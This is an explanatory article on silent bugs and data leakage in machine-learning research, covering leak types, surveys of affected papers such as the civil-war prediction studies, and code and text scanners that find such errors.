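# Silent bugs and data leakage in published machine-learning research

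## How a machine-learning experiment can finish without an error and still be wrong

A machine-learning experiment can run without an error and still give a wrong result because of a silent bug or data leakage. In these experiments, a program called a model learns a task from examples, and the researcher measures how well it performs on examples it did not learn from. A silent bug is a fault in the code that makes the result wrong without a crash, a warning or any other visible sign. Data leakage occurs when information that the model would not have in real use reaches it during training or selection, which usually makes the measured score too high. The two overlap because a misplaced line of code often causes leakage, but a decision about which data to use can also cause it, even when all the code works as the programmer intended.

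Scientists use these scores as evidence, for instance that tissue images carry information about gene mutations or that a new method works better than an old one, so a wrong score can put a wrong claim into the literature. If accidental errors can be published unnoticed, sabotage might be too. Sabotage here means deliberately changing research work so that its conclusion is wrong but the work looks sound.

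### The stages of an experiment

Suppose a researcher wants a model that predicts from a patient's record whether the patient has hypertension. Each record used to train the model contains some measurements (the predictors, or features) and a diagnosis (the label). If the features include the patient's medicines, the model can score very well by using anti-hypertensive drugs to infer a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), a survey that sorts leaks into eight types, cites a study that used these drugs as a predictor of hypertension. Recognizing the mistake takes medical knowledge, because to the software a column of drug names is as valid as a column of ages.

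Next the researcher splits the records into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is used to estimate how well it does on new cases. If some patients have several records, splitting at random by record can put the same person in both sets. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this fault in a study of tissue images. The study made a claim about new patients, but its test set included patients from the training set. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest.

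A common preprocessing step is to rescale each measurement by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Samsonau (2026) gives a wrong and a right version of this step as two short functions in *scicode-lint*, a tool that scans scientific code for methodological errors. The wrong version computes the mean and standard deviation from the training and test data combined, while the right one computes them from the training data alone and applies them to the test data. Both return arrays of the same shape. With thousands of records, the two versions may barely differ, but other misplaced steps do more obvious damage. Some researchers balance a rare class by adding copies of its cases, and if they do so before splitting the data, copies of one case can end up in both the training and test sets.

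Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The paper on *torchtest2* (2026), a tool for checking models written in the PyTorch library, describes a real program that shuffled inputs and labels independently. In the hypertension study, this would pair patients with other patients' diagnoses. The fault lowers the score, and a researcher who missed it might conclude that the records contain no useful information.

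Researchers usually train several models and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the test set, that score is partly luck. For example, if 20 models would each be right for 70% of new patients and their errors are independent, the best score among them on a 100-case test set will be about 79% on average. Researchers should choose the model using a separate portion of the data, or by cross-validation inside the training set, and use the test set only once.

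The score can also be misleading. If 95 patients in 100 are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate. One alternative is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The model that calls everyone healthy gets 0.5. The scoring code can also be wrong. One of the bugs in *torchtest2* is an accuracy computed on "broadcast" shapes. Given a column of 100 predictions and a row of 100 labels, a numerical library can stretch both into a 100-by-100 grid and compare every prediction with every label. The average of those 10,000 comparisons is still between 0 and 1, so it looks like an accuracy.

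A correct model can get a wrong score after it is saved and reloaded. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a user's report about TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. The user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and tested it on the same data. The accuracy was now 50%, which is chance with two classes, yet the program reported a loss of zero and no error message. The user caught the fault by testing both before and after saving. Tambon and colleagues point out that users who see only an odd result tend to suspect their own code.

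The last step is reporting the results. Papers usually compare the new method with an existing one, called a baseline. They often do so on a benchmark, a shared set of tasks with a scoring program that lets researchers compare methods across papers. Researchers still have to turn the output into tables and significance tests. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked the arithmetic and statistics of 49 papers on predicting software defects and found demonstrable errors in 22. They note that some errors were relatively trivial, such as transcription slips, so the 22 papers did not necessarily reach wrong conclusions.

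### Why the program does not stop

Many programming mistakes stop a program at once, such as a missing file or text passed to a function that needs a number. Mistakes in numerical code are less likely to do so, because array operations check that the dimensions fit together but not what the numbers represent. For example, a model designed for pixel values from 0 to 1 also runs without an error on values from 0 to 255. In *Hacker's guide to DL*, a lecture at MIT, Isola (2024) gives the example of a 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 array, in which a programmer can swap any two dimensions by mistake without changing the array's shape. Isola recommends testing the code on dummy data whose dimensions are prime numbers, which makes a wrong rearrangement more obvious.

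Training can partly hide a bug because the network learns to compensate for it. Andrej Karpathy's guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a programmer who mirrors some training images left to right to add variety, but forgets to mirror the labels to match. The network can still work well because it can learn to recognise a mirrored image and mirror its own answer. Another common bug mixes up the dimensions of an array, so that data from one example enter the calculations for another. The network typically learns to ignore the data from other examples. Karpathy writes that a badly configured network will usually "train but silently work a bit worse".

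A falling loss is weak evidence that an experiment is correct. It shows that the model is fitting the data and labels it receives, but these may be the wrong ones. In *Plumbline*, a checking system that Amazon uses for training large language models, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list what a loss curve cannot show, including whether the data code produced the right text and labels, whether saving and loading preserved the weights, and whether each step scaled the loss correctly. They found 61 problems across three training frameworks, 32 of which were silent. Comparing curves may not help either. According to *TTrace* (2025), another checking tool, a training program with a silent bug can produce curves similar to those of a correct one, both for the loss and for the gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves each weight.

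A wrong result is hard to notice because nobody knows the right score beforehand. A programmer can test a sorting routine by checking whether the list it returns is in order. Software engineers call such a source of right answers a test oracle. An experiment has no oracle for its main result, since a researcher who already knew how well the model should predict would have little reason to run it. The underlying software has a similar problem. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts the silent bugs in these libraries into nine categories and finds no general oracle for eight of them.

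Running more checks does not by itself make up for a missing oracle, meaning a known right answer to compare results with. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a faulty dataset that passed four robustness checks, none of which used a known right answer. When the researchers planted the same kind of fault in a dataset designed to include right answers, a mechanical check caught it at no cost. This evidence comes from one pipeline and one fault, but the reasoning is general.

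Researchers know some of the results that correct code should produce. Isola notes that before training, a classifier choosing among ten classes should have a loss near 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and one choosing between two classes should have a loss near 0.69. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* adds that a working model should reach the lowest achievable loss on a handful of examples, and should do worse when the programmer replaces all its inputs with zeros. These checks are good at catching code that prevents learning, but the hypertension model with the drug column would pass all of them.

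### Choosing predictors before cross-validation

When researchers don't know what result an experiment should give, they can test its method on simulated data for which the right answer is certain. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 predictors that are random noise unrelated to the class. Any classifier's true error rate on new cases is therefore 50%.

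One experiment used 50 cases whose predictors were random noise, unrelated to the label. It followed a procedure described as typical in fields such as genomics. The procedure computes each predictor's correlation with the label across all 50 cases and keeps the 100 most correlated predictors. It then uses those 100 to cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error was 3%. Inflation, the flawed procedure's score minus the correct procedure's score on the same data, was about 47 percentage points of accuracy.

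With 50 cases, the correlation between a random predictor and the label typically differs from zero by about 0.14. Among 5,000 such predictors, the 100 most strongly correlated with the label will have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more by chance. The researcher picked those 100 using the labels of all 50 cases, including those that later serve as test cases, so the chance correlations hold in the test cases too. When the textbook's authors drew ten cases at random, as five-fold cross-validation would, the chosen predictors still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels, when it should have been zero. Each correlation is weak, but the classifier measures similarity over all 100 predictors at once, so their effects add up.

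The correct procedure uses the same operations in a different order:

1. Divide the 50 cases at random into parts, say five parts of ten.
2. Set one part aside, and pick the best 100 predictors using only the other 40 cases.
3. Train the classifier on those 40 cases with those 100 predictors.
4. Predict the labels of the ten cases set aside, and count the errors.
5. Return to step 2 for the next part, choosing the predictors afresh, and pool the errors at the end.

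In this order, the chosen predictors have an average correlation of about zero with the labels of the held-out cases, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

Cross-validation can estimate error correctly on average, even with hundreds of predictors, if each round repeats the choice of predictor. A simulation in the textbook tested an objection raised by a scientist at a laboratory meeting, which was roughly that one of those predictors will split the whole dataset well by luck, so it will also split any part of it well. The simulation used 20 cases, 500 noise predictors and a classifier that uses a single predictor, chosen again in every round. The average error estimate over 50 simulated datasets was about 50%, as it should be, though single estimates varied a good deal.

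The same mistake, selecting predictors before cross-validation, also occurs with real data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman say they have seen it many times in papers in leading journals. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter on feature selection, describes Ambroise and McLachlan's 2002 re-examination of analyses with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation after selection gave error rates close to zero, while samples held out from the whole process gave rates 15 to 20% higher. In one case, the flawed procedure could reach zero error even with randomly scrambled labels.

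Running the whole procedure on scrambled labels also works as a test, because it should then do no better than chance. The test will not catch every leak. The hypertension study would pass it despite its leak, because scrambling also breaks the link between the drug column and the diagnosis.

Sources disagree about whether all preprocessing must happen inside the cross-validation loop. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman allow one exception, for screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that such steps can also bias the estimate. It is safest to put every step that learns from the data inside the loop.

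### Running the code again

Rerunning an experiment's code can show that its numbers are reproducible, but not that the result is right. Much of machine learning relies on random choices, such as how the data is split and which weights the model starts with. A program generates these choices from a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the run but not the method, and fixing it should let another researcher obtain the same numbers. This can fail without an error message. Samsonau's tool found a published repository for sound-synthesis software that accepts a seed as an option but never uses it, so setting the same seed twice produces two different splits of the data.

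That fault prevents an exact rerun, but the method may still be sound. The textbook recipe is flawed, yet with a fixed seed it returns the same wrong error rate every time. Running fresh data through the same procedure would not expose the error either, since the 3% is an average over 50 simulations.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish computational reproducibility from a broader standard of reproducibility. A finding is computationally reproducible if others can obtain it again from the exact code and data used in the original study. It meets the broader standard if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Princeton University's project page for the same research, calls the first standard too narrow because a paper with outright bugs in its code would meet it. Under the broader standard, a reproducibility failure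 is a published result that does not hold once someone corrects the errors in its data, code or analysis. The underlying claim may still be true even though the evidence for it has failed.

Released code is still useful because other people can inspect it. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that came with complete code and data. In four of them, they found leakage that nobody could have caught by reading the papers alone.

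Whether a flaw changes a paper's conclusion depends on what the paper compares. If a leak adds five points to both the new method and the baseline, both scores are wrong but the ranking stays the same. In the civil-war papers, the baseline was logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The leaks raised the complex models' scores more than the baseline's because the complex models fitted the false patterns more readily. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' reported advantage almost disappeared.

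## Surveys of published papers for data leakage

Researchers have found data leakage in published papers from at least 30 fields, and in some fields in most of the papers they checked. The surveys do not give a single rate for all research that uses machine learning, because the teams chose papers in different ways and looked for different faults.

### How Kapoor and Narayanan made their count

Kapoor and Narayanan made the widest count by collecting reviews in which other researchers had documented errors in their own fields. Their 2023 paper covers 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identify 294 affected papers. They also keep a running list on Princeton University's project page. That list, last updated in May 2024, covers 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

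Kapoor and Narayanan call their 2023 figure a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers, so they would have missed any leak visible only in the code or data.

Leakage is the only fault that all the reviews report. In the 2023 set, ten of the 22 also mention poor data and four mention a misleading choice of score. The agreement on leakage is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that documented failures and would have left out any that found nothing wrong.

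The count also covers only what they call ML-based science, meaning studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They exclude research that aims to improve machine-learning methods.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort eight types of leak into three groups. The first group covers four ways of failing to keep the training and test sets apart. The crudest is having no test set and scoring the model on its training data. A 2001 review on the running list found this in all 15 papers it covered on family relations. The second type is preprocessing the two sets together, for example by using both to estimate missing values. The third is selecting features using both sets, which is the mistake in the random-noise simulation described earlier. In 2022, reviewers reported this mistake in 23 of 41 genomics papers. The fourth is duplicates, where the same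 record appears in both sets.

The second group has a single type of leakage, features that the model should not have. The blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension study are one example. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* covers another, the diagnosis codes in hospital records. Hospitals usually finalise these codes after a patient leaves, so a model that uses them to predict events during the same stay is using information that would not be available yet.

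In the third group, the test set does not match the cases that the scientific claim is about. One type is temporal leakage, as when a researcher trains a forecasting model on data from 1995 and tests it on data from 1990. Another is dependence between training and test cases, as when both sets include the same patients, or proteins from the same family. This is a fault only if the claim is about new patients or new families. If a phone learns its owner's gestures, researchers can reasonably test it on the same owner. The last type is sampling bias, as in a study on predicting autism where the researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made the test easier than real use would be.

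Counting sampling bias as leakage stretches the term, since no information passed from the test set to the model in the autism study. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count it, but they include it because it also produces false correlations between features and outcome, which inflate scores. Excluding it might not change the total much, because only one review on the running list, covering three ecology papers, reports sampling bias alone, though five others report it mixed with other faults.

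### Rates in separate fields

Twenty of the 41 reviews on the running list state how many papers the reviewers examined. These are eight of them:

| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers affected | Share | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% | Illegitimate features, temporal leakage, dependent cases |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% | No test set, joint preprocessing, joint feature selection, illegitimate features, sampling bias |
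| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% | No test set, joint preprocessing, illegitimate features, others |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | 68% | Joint feature selection |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% | No test set, joint preprocessing |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% | No test set, duplicates, sampling bias |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% | Temporal leakage |
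| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% | Dependent cases |

Across all 20 reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were affected. That percentage depends heavily on which reviews happen to exist, and it falls to 48% without the review of law papers.

The two radiology reviews' rates, 78% and 26%, are hard to compare because the 2022 team reported faults in preprocessing, feature selection and choice of features that do not appear in the 2021 review. The rates could differ because the papers differed, because the checks differed, or both. Similarly, the 15% for neuroimaging covers only dependence between training and test cases, so it is not the field's rate for all types of leakage.

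The other 21 reviews give no denominator, and seven of them concern a single paper. They show that a fault occurred in a field but not how often, so the 648 is best read as a count of known cases.

### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also did their own review of research on predicting civil war. Political scientists use features such as a country's wealth and political system to predict where civil wars will break out. Their older models use logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. Several recent papers had claimed far better results from more complex models, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

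Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. Fifteen of them focused on predicting civil war and used separate training and test data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the text and code of all 12 for errors. When they found an error, they corrected it and reran the analysis, keeping everything else as close to the original as they could. They found leakage in four papers, which were also the only ones of the 12 to claim that complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

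In three of the papers, the leak came from how one team had filled in missing values. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used a program that replaces each missing value with an estimate, a step called imputation. They ran it on the training and test data together, and the program used the outcome, war or peace, to make its estimates, so the filled-in test data contained information about the outcomes the model was meant to predict. More than 95% of the values in the test set had been missing, which the paper did not report, and 70 of the 90 features had no real test values.

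This leak helped the random forest more than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the reason with one feature, agricultural exports as a share of national income. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped considerably. In the filled-in training data they did not overlap, and the peace values sat in a narrow band, close to where the peace cases in the test set also clustered. A random forest can learn that any value inside such a band means peace, whereas logistic regression can learn only that war becomes steadily more or less likely as the value rises.

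They also reproduced the effect in a simulation with 1,000 war cases, 1,000 peace cases and one feature. The feature averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases, so even with complete data the best possible classifier would be right only about 69% of the time. They deleted between 0 and 95% of the values and filled the gaps with the same program, using the training and test sets together. Accuracy rose as they deleted more values, though it should have fallen because less real information remained.

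Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released with its missing values already filled in. They split it into training and test sets themselves, but too late to prevent the leak. The released dataset also listed peace in 777 rows where the original source did not record whether a war had begun. Kapoor and Narayanan could not establish how those values got there.

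Wang's paper was one of two published critiques of the methods of Muchlinski and colleagues, who replied to both with revised code. Neither critique had identified the imputation error, and it was still present in the revised code.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), whose paper is mainly about forecasting Supreme Court decisions, made a separate mistake in predicting civil war. Their features included other records of the same wars, such as the number in progress according to a different catalogue, so the model's inputs already contained the outcome in another form.

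The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression in each paper. The scores are AUC for the first three papers and accuracy for the last.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
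| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, logistic regression performed better in two papers and almost equally well in the other two. The small advantage that Wang's model kept also depended on cross-validation, which mixes earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on years before 1988 and tested them on later years, logistic regression scored 0.80 and Wang's model scored 0.77.

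The last row of the table differs from the others because the complex model's lead was tiny before the correction and barely changed after it. The leak had raised both models' scores by about the same amount. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had also compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before, which was right 97.5% of the time. The best models had appeared to beat this rule with the leak in place, but none did after the correction.

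The corrected scores give only an approximate measure of the leak's effect. For Muchlinski and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan had to switch to another imputation program because the original cannot handle features with no real values. Some of the fall from 0.94 to 0.64 may come from that switch. Kapoor and Narayanan also say they do not endorse testing on data that is 95% missing. The comparisons for Colaresi and Mahmood and for Wang isolate the leak's effect better, because the same program filled the gaps in the training and test sets separately. The best scores in those comparisons still fell by 0.16 and 0.12.

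The leakage in four of the 12 papers came from two independent mistakes. One team chose bad features, and another team's unnoticed imputation error spread to two more papers through a shared dataset. An estimate of how often researchers make such errors would therefore count two errors rather than four.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions to catch faults like these, which the text of a paper does not reveal. Authors have to justify their data split, their features and their choice of test set. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that the sheet would have exposed all four leaks, but readers can verify the answers only if the code and data are available.

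Some of the eight papers without leakage had other flaws. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their model comparisons. One of these nine, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), tested its models on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Its main model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to support the paper's claim that the model outperformed the alternatives.

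### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Most reviews cannot support an estimate for a whole literature because the reviewers did not choose papers at random. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample. Software defect prediction means using a model to identify the parts of a program likely to contain bugs. The team searched a database for papers from 2019 to 2023 and drew from the results in random order until they had about 20 relevant papers for each year. This gave 101 papers, about 6% of the estimated total, and two team members read nearly every one.

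Destefanis and colleagues found that 24 of the 101 papers did not test their models on separate data, and they could not tell whether another seven did. Allowing for sampling error, the share of papers in this literature that do not test on separate data is probably between 16% and 33%. The true rate of leakage could be higher, because they did not check whether information had leaked into the training data of the papers that did use separate test data. They saw no overall improvement across the five years.

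They counted 427 issues and found only one paper without any. These figures need careful interpretation because the nine kinds of issue include keeping a paper behind a paywall and failing to link to the code, neither of which makes a result wrong.

They also found two papers with signs of fraud, in which odd phrases replaced ordinary ones, such as "novel insects" for "new bugs". Such phrases often come from software that disguises copied text. They appear from the start of each paper, yet other researchers had cited both.

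Leakage is often hard to confirm in research on language models because many developers do not disclose their training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged leakage to be present in 15, partly present in five and likely in another 27. "Likely" usually meant that the test data had been online before the cutoff date of the model's training data, so the model had probably learned from it, but outsiders could not prove it. The share of affected papers is 28% without the likely cases and 65% with them. Only ten of the 47 papers in these three groups discussed the problem.

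Some medical surveys report similarly high rates. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. Researchers in this field often cut each recording into short segments to get more training examples. In 41 papers, they then split the data by segment instead of by person, so the model could score well by recognising individuals. In 34, they selected features using all the data. Fourteen papers had both faults, so 61 of the 95 (64%) had at least one. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of studies on tears in the body's main artery, gives almost the same rate. In 25 of its 40 studies, researchers selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data.

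### How the method of review affects the count

A 2026 review of brain imaging studies, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, seems to contradict these findings, rating 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. The reviewers based these ratings on how the studies described their handling and splitting of the data, and almost all the studies described a split explicitly. Practice in that field may be better, but researchers can describe a correct split and still select features on the full dataset. The reviewers also note that differences in preprocessing and feature extraction leave room for less obvious leaks.

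When a paper does not fully report its methods, reviewers must decide whether to count it as suspect. In the aortic review, 32 studies rescaled their data, and 25 of those did not report whether they had calculated the scaling from the training set alone. Depending on how strict they were, reviewers could count all 25 as suspect or none. Racz and Csukly counted unclear cases separately. They could not tell how 13 papers had split their data or how ten had selected features.

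Readers can occasionally detect leakage from a paper's text alone. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines a 2021 paper on drones that recognise distress gestures. The 2021 paper reported more than 99% accuracy, but its data came from only six people, and its test set was a random 10% of the samples. Such a split puts the same people in both the training and test sets, so the score is weak evidence of how well a drone would recognise gestures from someone outside the dataset.

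Varga first became suspicious because the accuracy was so high. Checks that start this way will tend to catch leaks in papers with outstanding results and miss leaks that only lift a poor method to a respectable score. Reviewers may also have chosen to survey a field because they already suspected a problem, which would make the published rates higher than those in fields nobody has examined.

### Whether the claim survives

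As with any reproducibility failure, the claim behind a leaky result may still be true, perhaps in narrower circumstances than the authors asserted. A leak does not mean that they were careless. On Princeton University's project page, Narayanan reports several reproducibility failures in his own applied work and expects more.

Studies with leakage tend to report better results. In the schizophrenia survey, the median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found average accuracies of 95% in those with high leakage and 80% in those with none. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review of 44 studies, reports that near-perfect accuracy was associated with weaker methods.

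These gaps do not measure how much leakage inflates results, because the studies also differ in other ways. For example, a team that splits its data carefully may also work with harder cases. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem with controlled experiments, in which leaks in selection had the largest effect.

Another way to test a claim is to remove the suspect studies and check whether it still holds. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) did this for research on depression in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*. Long and colleagues (2024) had pooled the results of studies that predicted whether a patient's treatment would work, and concluded that MRI brain scans were better predictors than clinical information. Van de Mortel and van Wingen found descriptions of procedures consistent with leakage in at least 20 of the MRI studies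 (45%) and five of the clinical studies (38%). In these studies, researchers had looked for variables that differed between patients who did and did not respond to treatment, then used those variables to predict the response of the same patients.

The pooled measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive prediction in patients who responded with the odds in patients who did not. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is useless. Excluding the suspect studies lowered the ratio from about 12.6 to 7.5 for MRI and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical information. MRI still did better, but the difference was now only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Even this smaller lead may be overstated, because many of the remaining MRI studies tested their models by leaving out one patient at a time, which van de Mortel and van Wingen warn can overestimate performance in this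 setting.

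## Audits of released code and paper text

Kapoor and Narayanan found the civil-war leaks by reading code and rerunning it, which is too slow for thousands of papers. Other teams have automated the search with programs that scan code, papers or both. Their counts depend on what each team treats as an error and on how good its detector is. A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors, and its recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Low precision inflates the error count, and low recall reduces it.

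### Scanning code for known mistakes

In 2022, Yang and colleagues scanned more than 100,000 notebooks from Kaggle, a website where people share data-science code and compete to build models. Their program traced how data moved through the code, without running it, to detect three kinds of leakage: joint preprocessing of training and test data, overlap between the two sets, and repeated use of one test set. Samsonau reports that the program was 92.9% accurate on validation cases.

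An accurate program can still have low precision, though. Suppose that 10 notebooks in 100 leak and that the program is right about 92.9% of both the leaky and the clean ones. It would flag about nine leaky notebooks and six clean ones, so only 59% of the notebooks it flagged would leak. Kaggle notebooks are also a poor guide to published research, since anyone can post one.

Samsonau's scicode-lint, released in March 2026, checks code from published papers that apply machine learning to fields such as chemistry, biology and economics. It looks for 66 kinds of mistake, each with a yes-or-no question written by a large language model, such as whether a program computes a mean from data that includes the test set. A small model reads a file of code and answers all 66 questions. In the evaluation, another large model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each reported mistake was real.

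The first sample had 38 papers. Samsonau scanned only files that contained a whole machine-learning pipeline, and 32 of the papers had such files. Of those 32, 24 (75%) had at least one confirmed finding. The judge accepted 85 of 137 alarms, a precision of 62%. Samsonau had used this sample to improve the questions, so a second sample gives a fairer test. In that sample, 12 of the 17 papers with suitable files (71%) had a confirmed finding, and precision was 54%.

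Precision was much worse for "critical" findings, which include data leakage and training code that fails to clear the gradients from the previous step. In the first sample, the judge accepted only five of 21 critical alarms (24%), so at most five of the 32 papers (16%) had an accepted critical finding.

Many of the other confirmed findings could not have made a published result wrong. They include slow loops and a model file that will not load on a computer without a graphics card. The loading fault is not silent, because the program stops. Samsonau gives an example of a confirmed finding from each of the five categories of mistake, and only one of the five would inflate a score. In that example, a forecasting project cut a series into overlapping windows before splitting it, so neighbouring windows shared data points.

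No person checked these findings. The judge model was given the small model's explanation of each alleged bug before deciding, and it came from the same model family as the model that wrote the questions. Samsonau's only test against human labels used notebooks from Yang and colleagues. Scicode-lint caught every case of joint preprocessing, with 65% precision. It caught only 18% of the cases where a notebook reused its test set, and none of the cases where the training and test sets overlapped.

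Refining the questions over three rounds reduced false alarms on the first sample from 408 to 45, but it also reduced accepted findings from 116 to 85. Samsonau did not measure recall on the published papers, so those without a confirmed finding may still contain errors.

### The PyTorch and NumPy seeding fault

A scan can also look for one well-understood fault. The best-known example involves PyTorch and another Python library, NumPy, which handles arrays and random numbers. Researchers often alter training images at random, for instance by cropping each one at a random position, so that the network sees more variety. This is called augmentation. To save time, PyTorch can start several worker processes that load and alter images in parallel. In older versions, this could go wrong as follows:

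1. The main program holds the state of NumPy's random number generator. The state determines every number that the generator will produce next.
2. At the start of an epoch, which is one pass through the training data, the computer creates the workers by copying the main program. Each copy includes the generator's state.
3. All the workers therefore draw the same sequence of numbers, and they crop their different images at the same sequence of positions.
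4. The workers shut down at the end of the epoch. If the main program has drawn no NumPy numbers in the meantime, its state is unchanged, so the next epoch's workers repeat the whole sequence.

PyTorch's release notes for version 1.9 demonstrate this with two workers and a dataset that returns a random number for each of four items. In version 1.8.1, each worker drew 340 and 7512 for its two items, and both drew the same numbers in the second epoch. In version 1.9, all eight numbers across the two epochs were different.

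Training runs normally with this fault, but the network trains on less varied data than the researcher intended. Unless the program also shuffles the images, each one gets the same crop in every epoch.

In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa reported a scan of public projects on GitHub. More than 95% of those that used NumPy's random numbers with parallel data loading had the fault. He also found it in PyTorch's official tutorial and in code from OpenAI and Nvidia. The percentage is so high partly because the fault was the default behaviour, which programmers had to take steps to avoid. It does not apply to all PyTorch projects, many of which generate their random numbers in other ways.

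Some programmers objected that this was not a bug, because PyTorch's documentation warned about identical random numbers and explained how to give each worker its own seed. In *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user who ran into the problem called it "not a bug, just a gotcha". That is a fair defence of the library, which worked as documented, but a researcher who missed the warning may still have published an inaccurate description of the training. Even then, the published score may be correct for the network that the faulty training produced. Counting repositories does not show how much the scores would change if the researchers fixed the fault and retrained.

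PyTorch changed the default in version 1.9, and each worker now gets a NumPy seed computed from a shared number and the worker's own number (PyTorch, *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker*). The change protects new experiments but does not correct results from older versions. *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022), a post by the security company Trail of Bits about a code-searching program, cites Pärnamaa as saying that the fault still existed in Keras, another library.

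Trail of Bits also published a search rule for the fault. It flags any PyTorch dataset that draws a random integer from NumPy when fetching an item. The rule does not check whether the project seeds its workers properly elsewhere, so it will also flag correct code.

### Scanning the text of papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) checked the text of 2,500 papers for mistakes, sampling at random from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. Their checker uses the language model GPT-5 twice, first to list possible mistakes, then to remove false alarms and mark the mistakes that might be "substantive". They counted only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a table that contradicts the text or a reference to the wrong equation. They told the checker to ignore matters of judgement, including the design of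 experiments.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics and 9% in tables or figures. About 27% of papers had at least one potentially substantive flag.

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags in 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263 (83%). The false alarms often came from converting the paper to plain text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square-root sign and made a correct formula look wrong.

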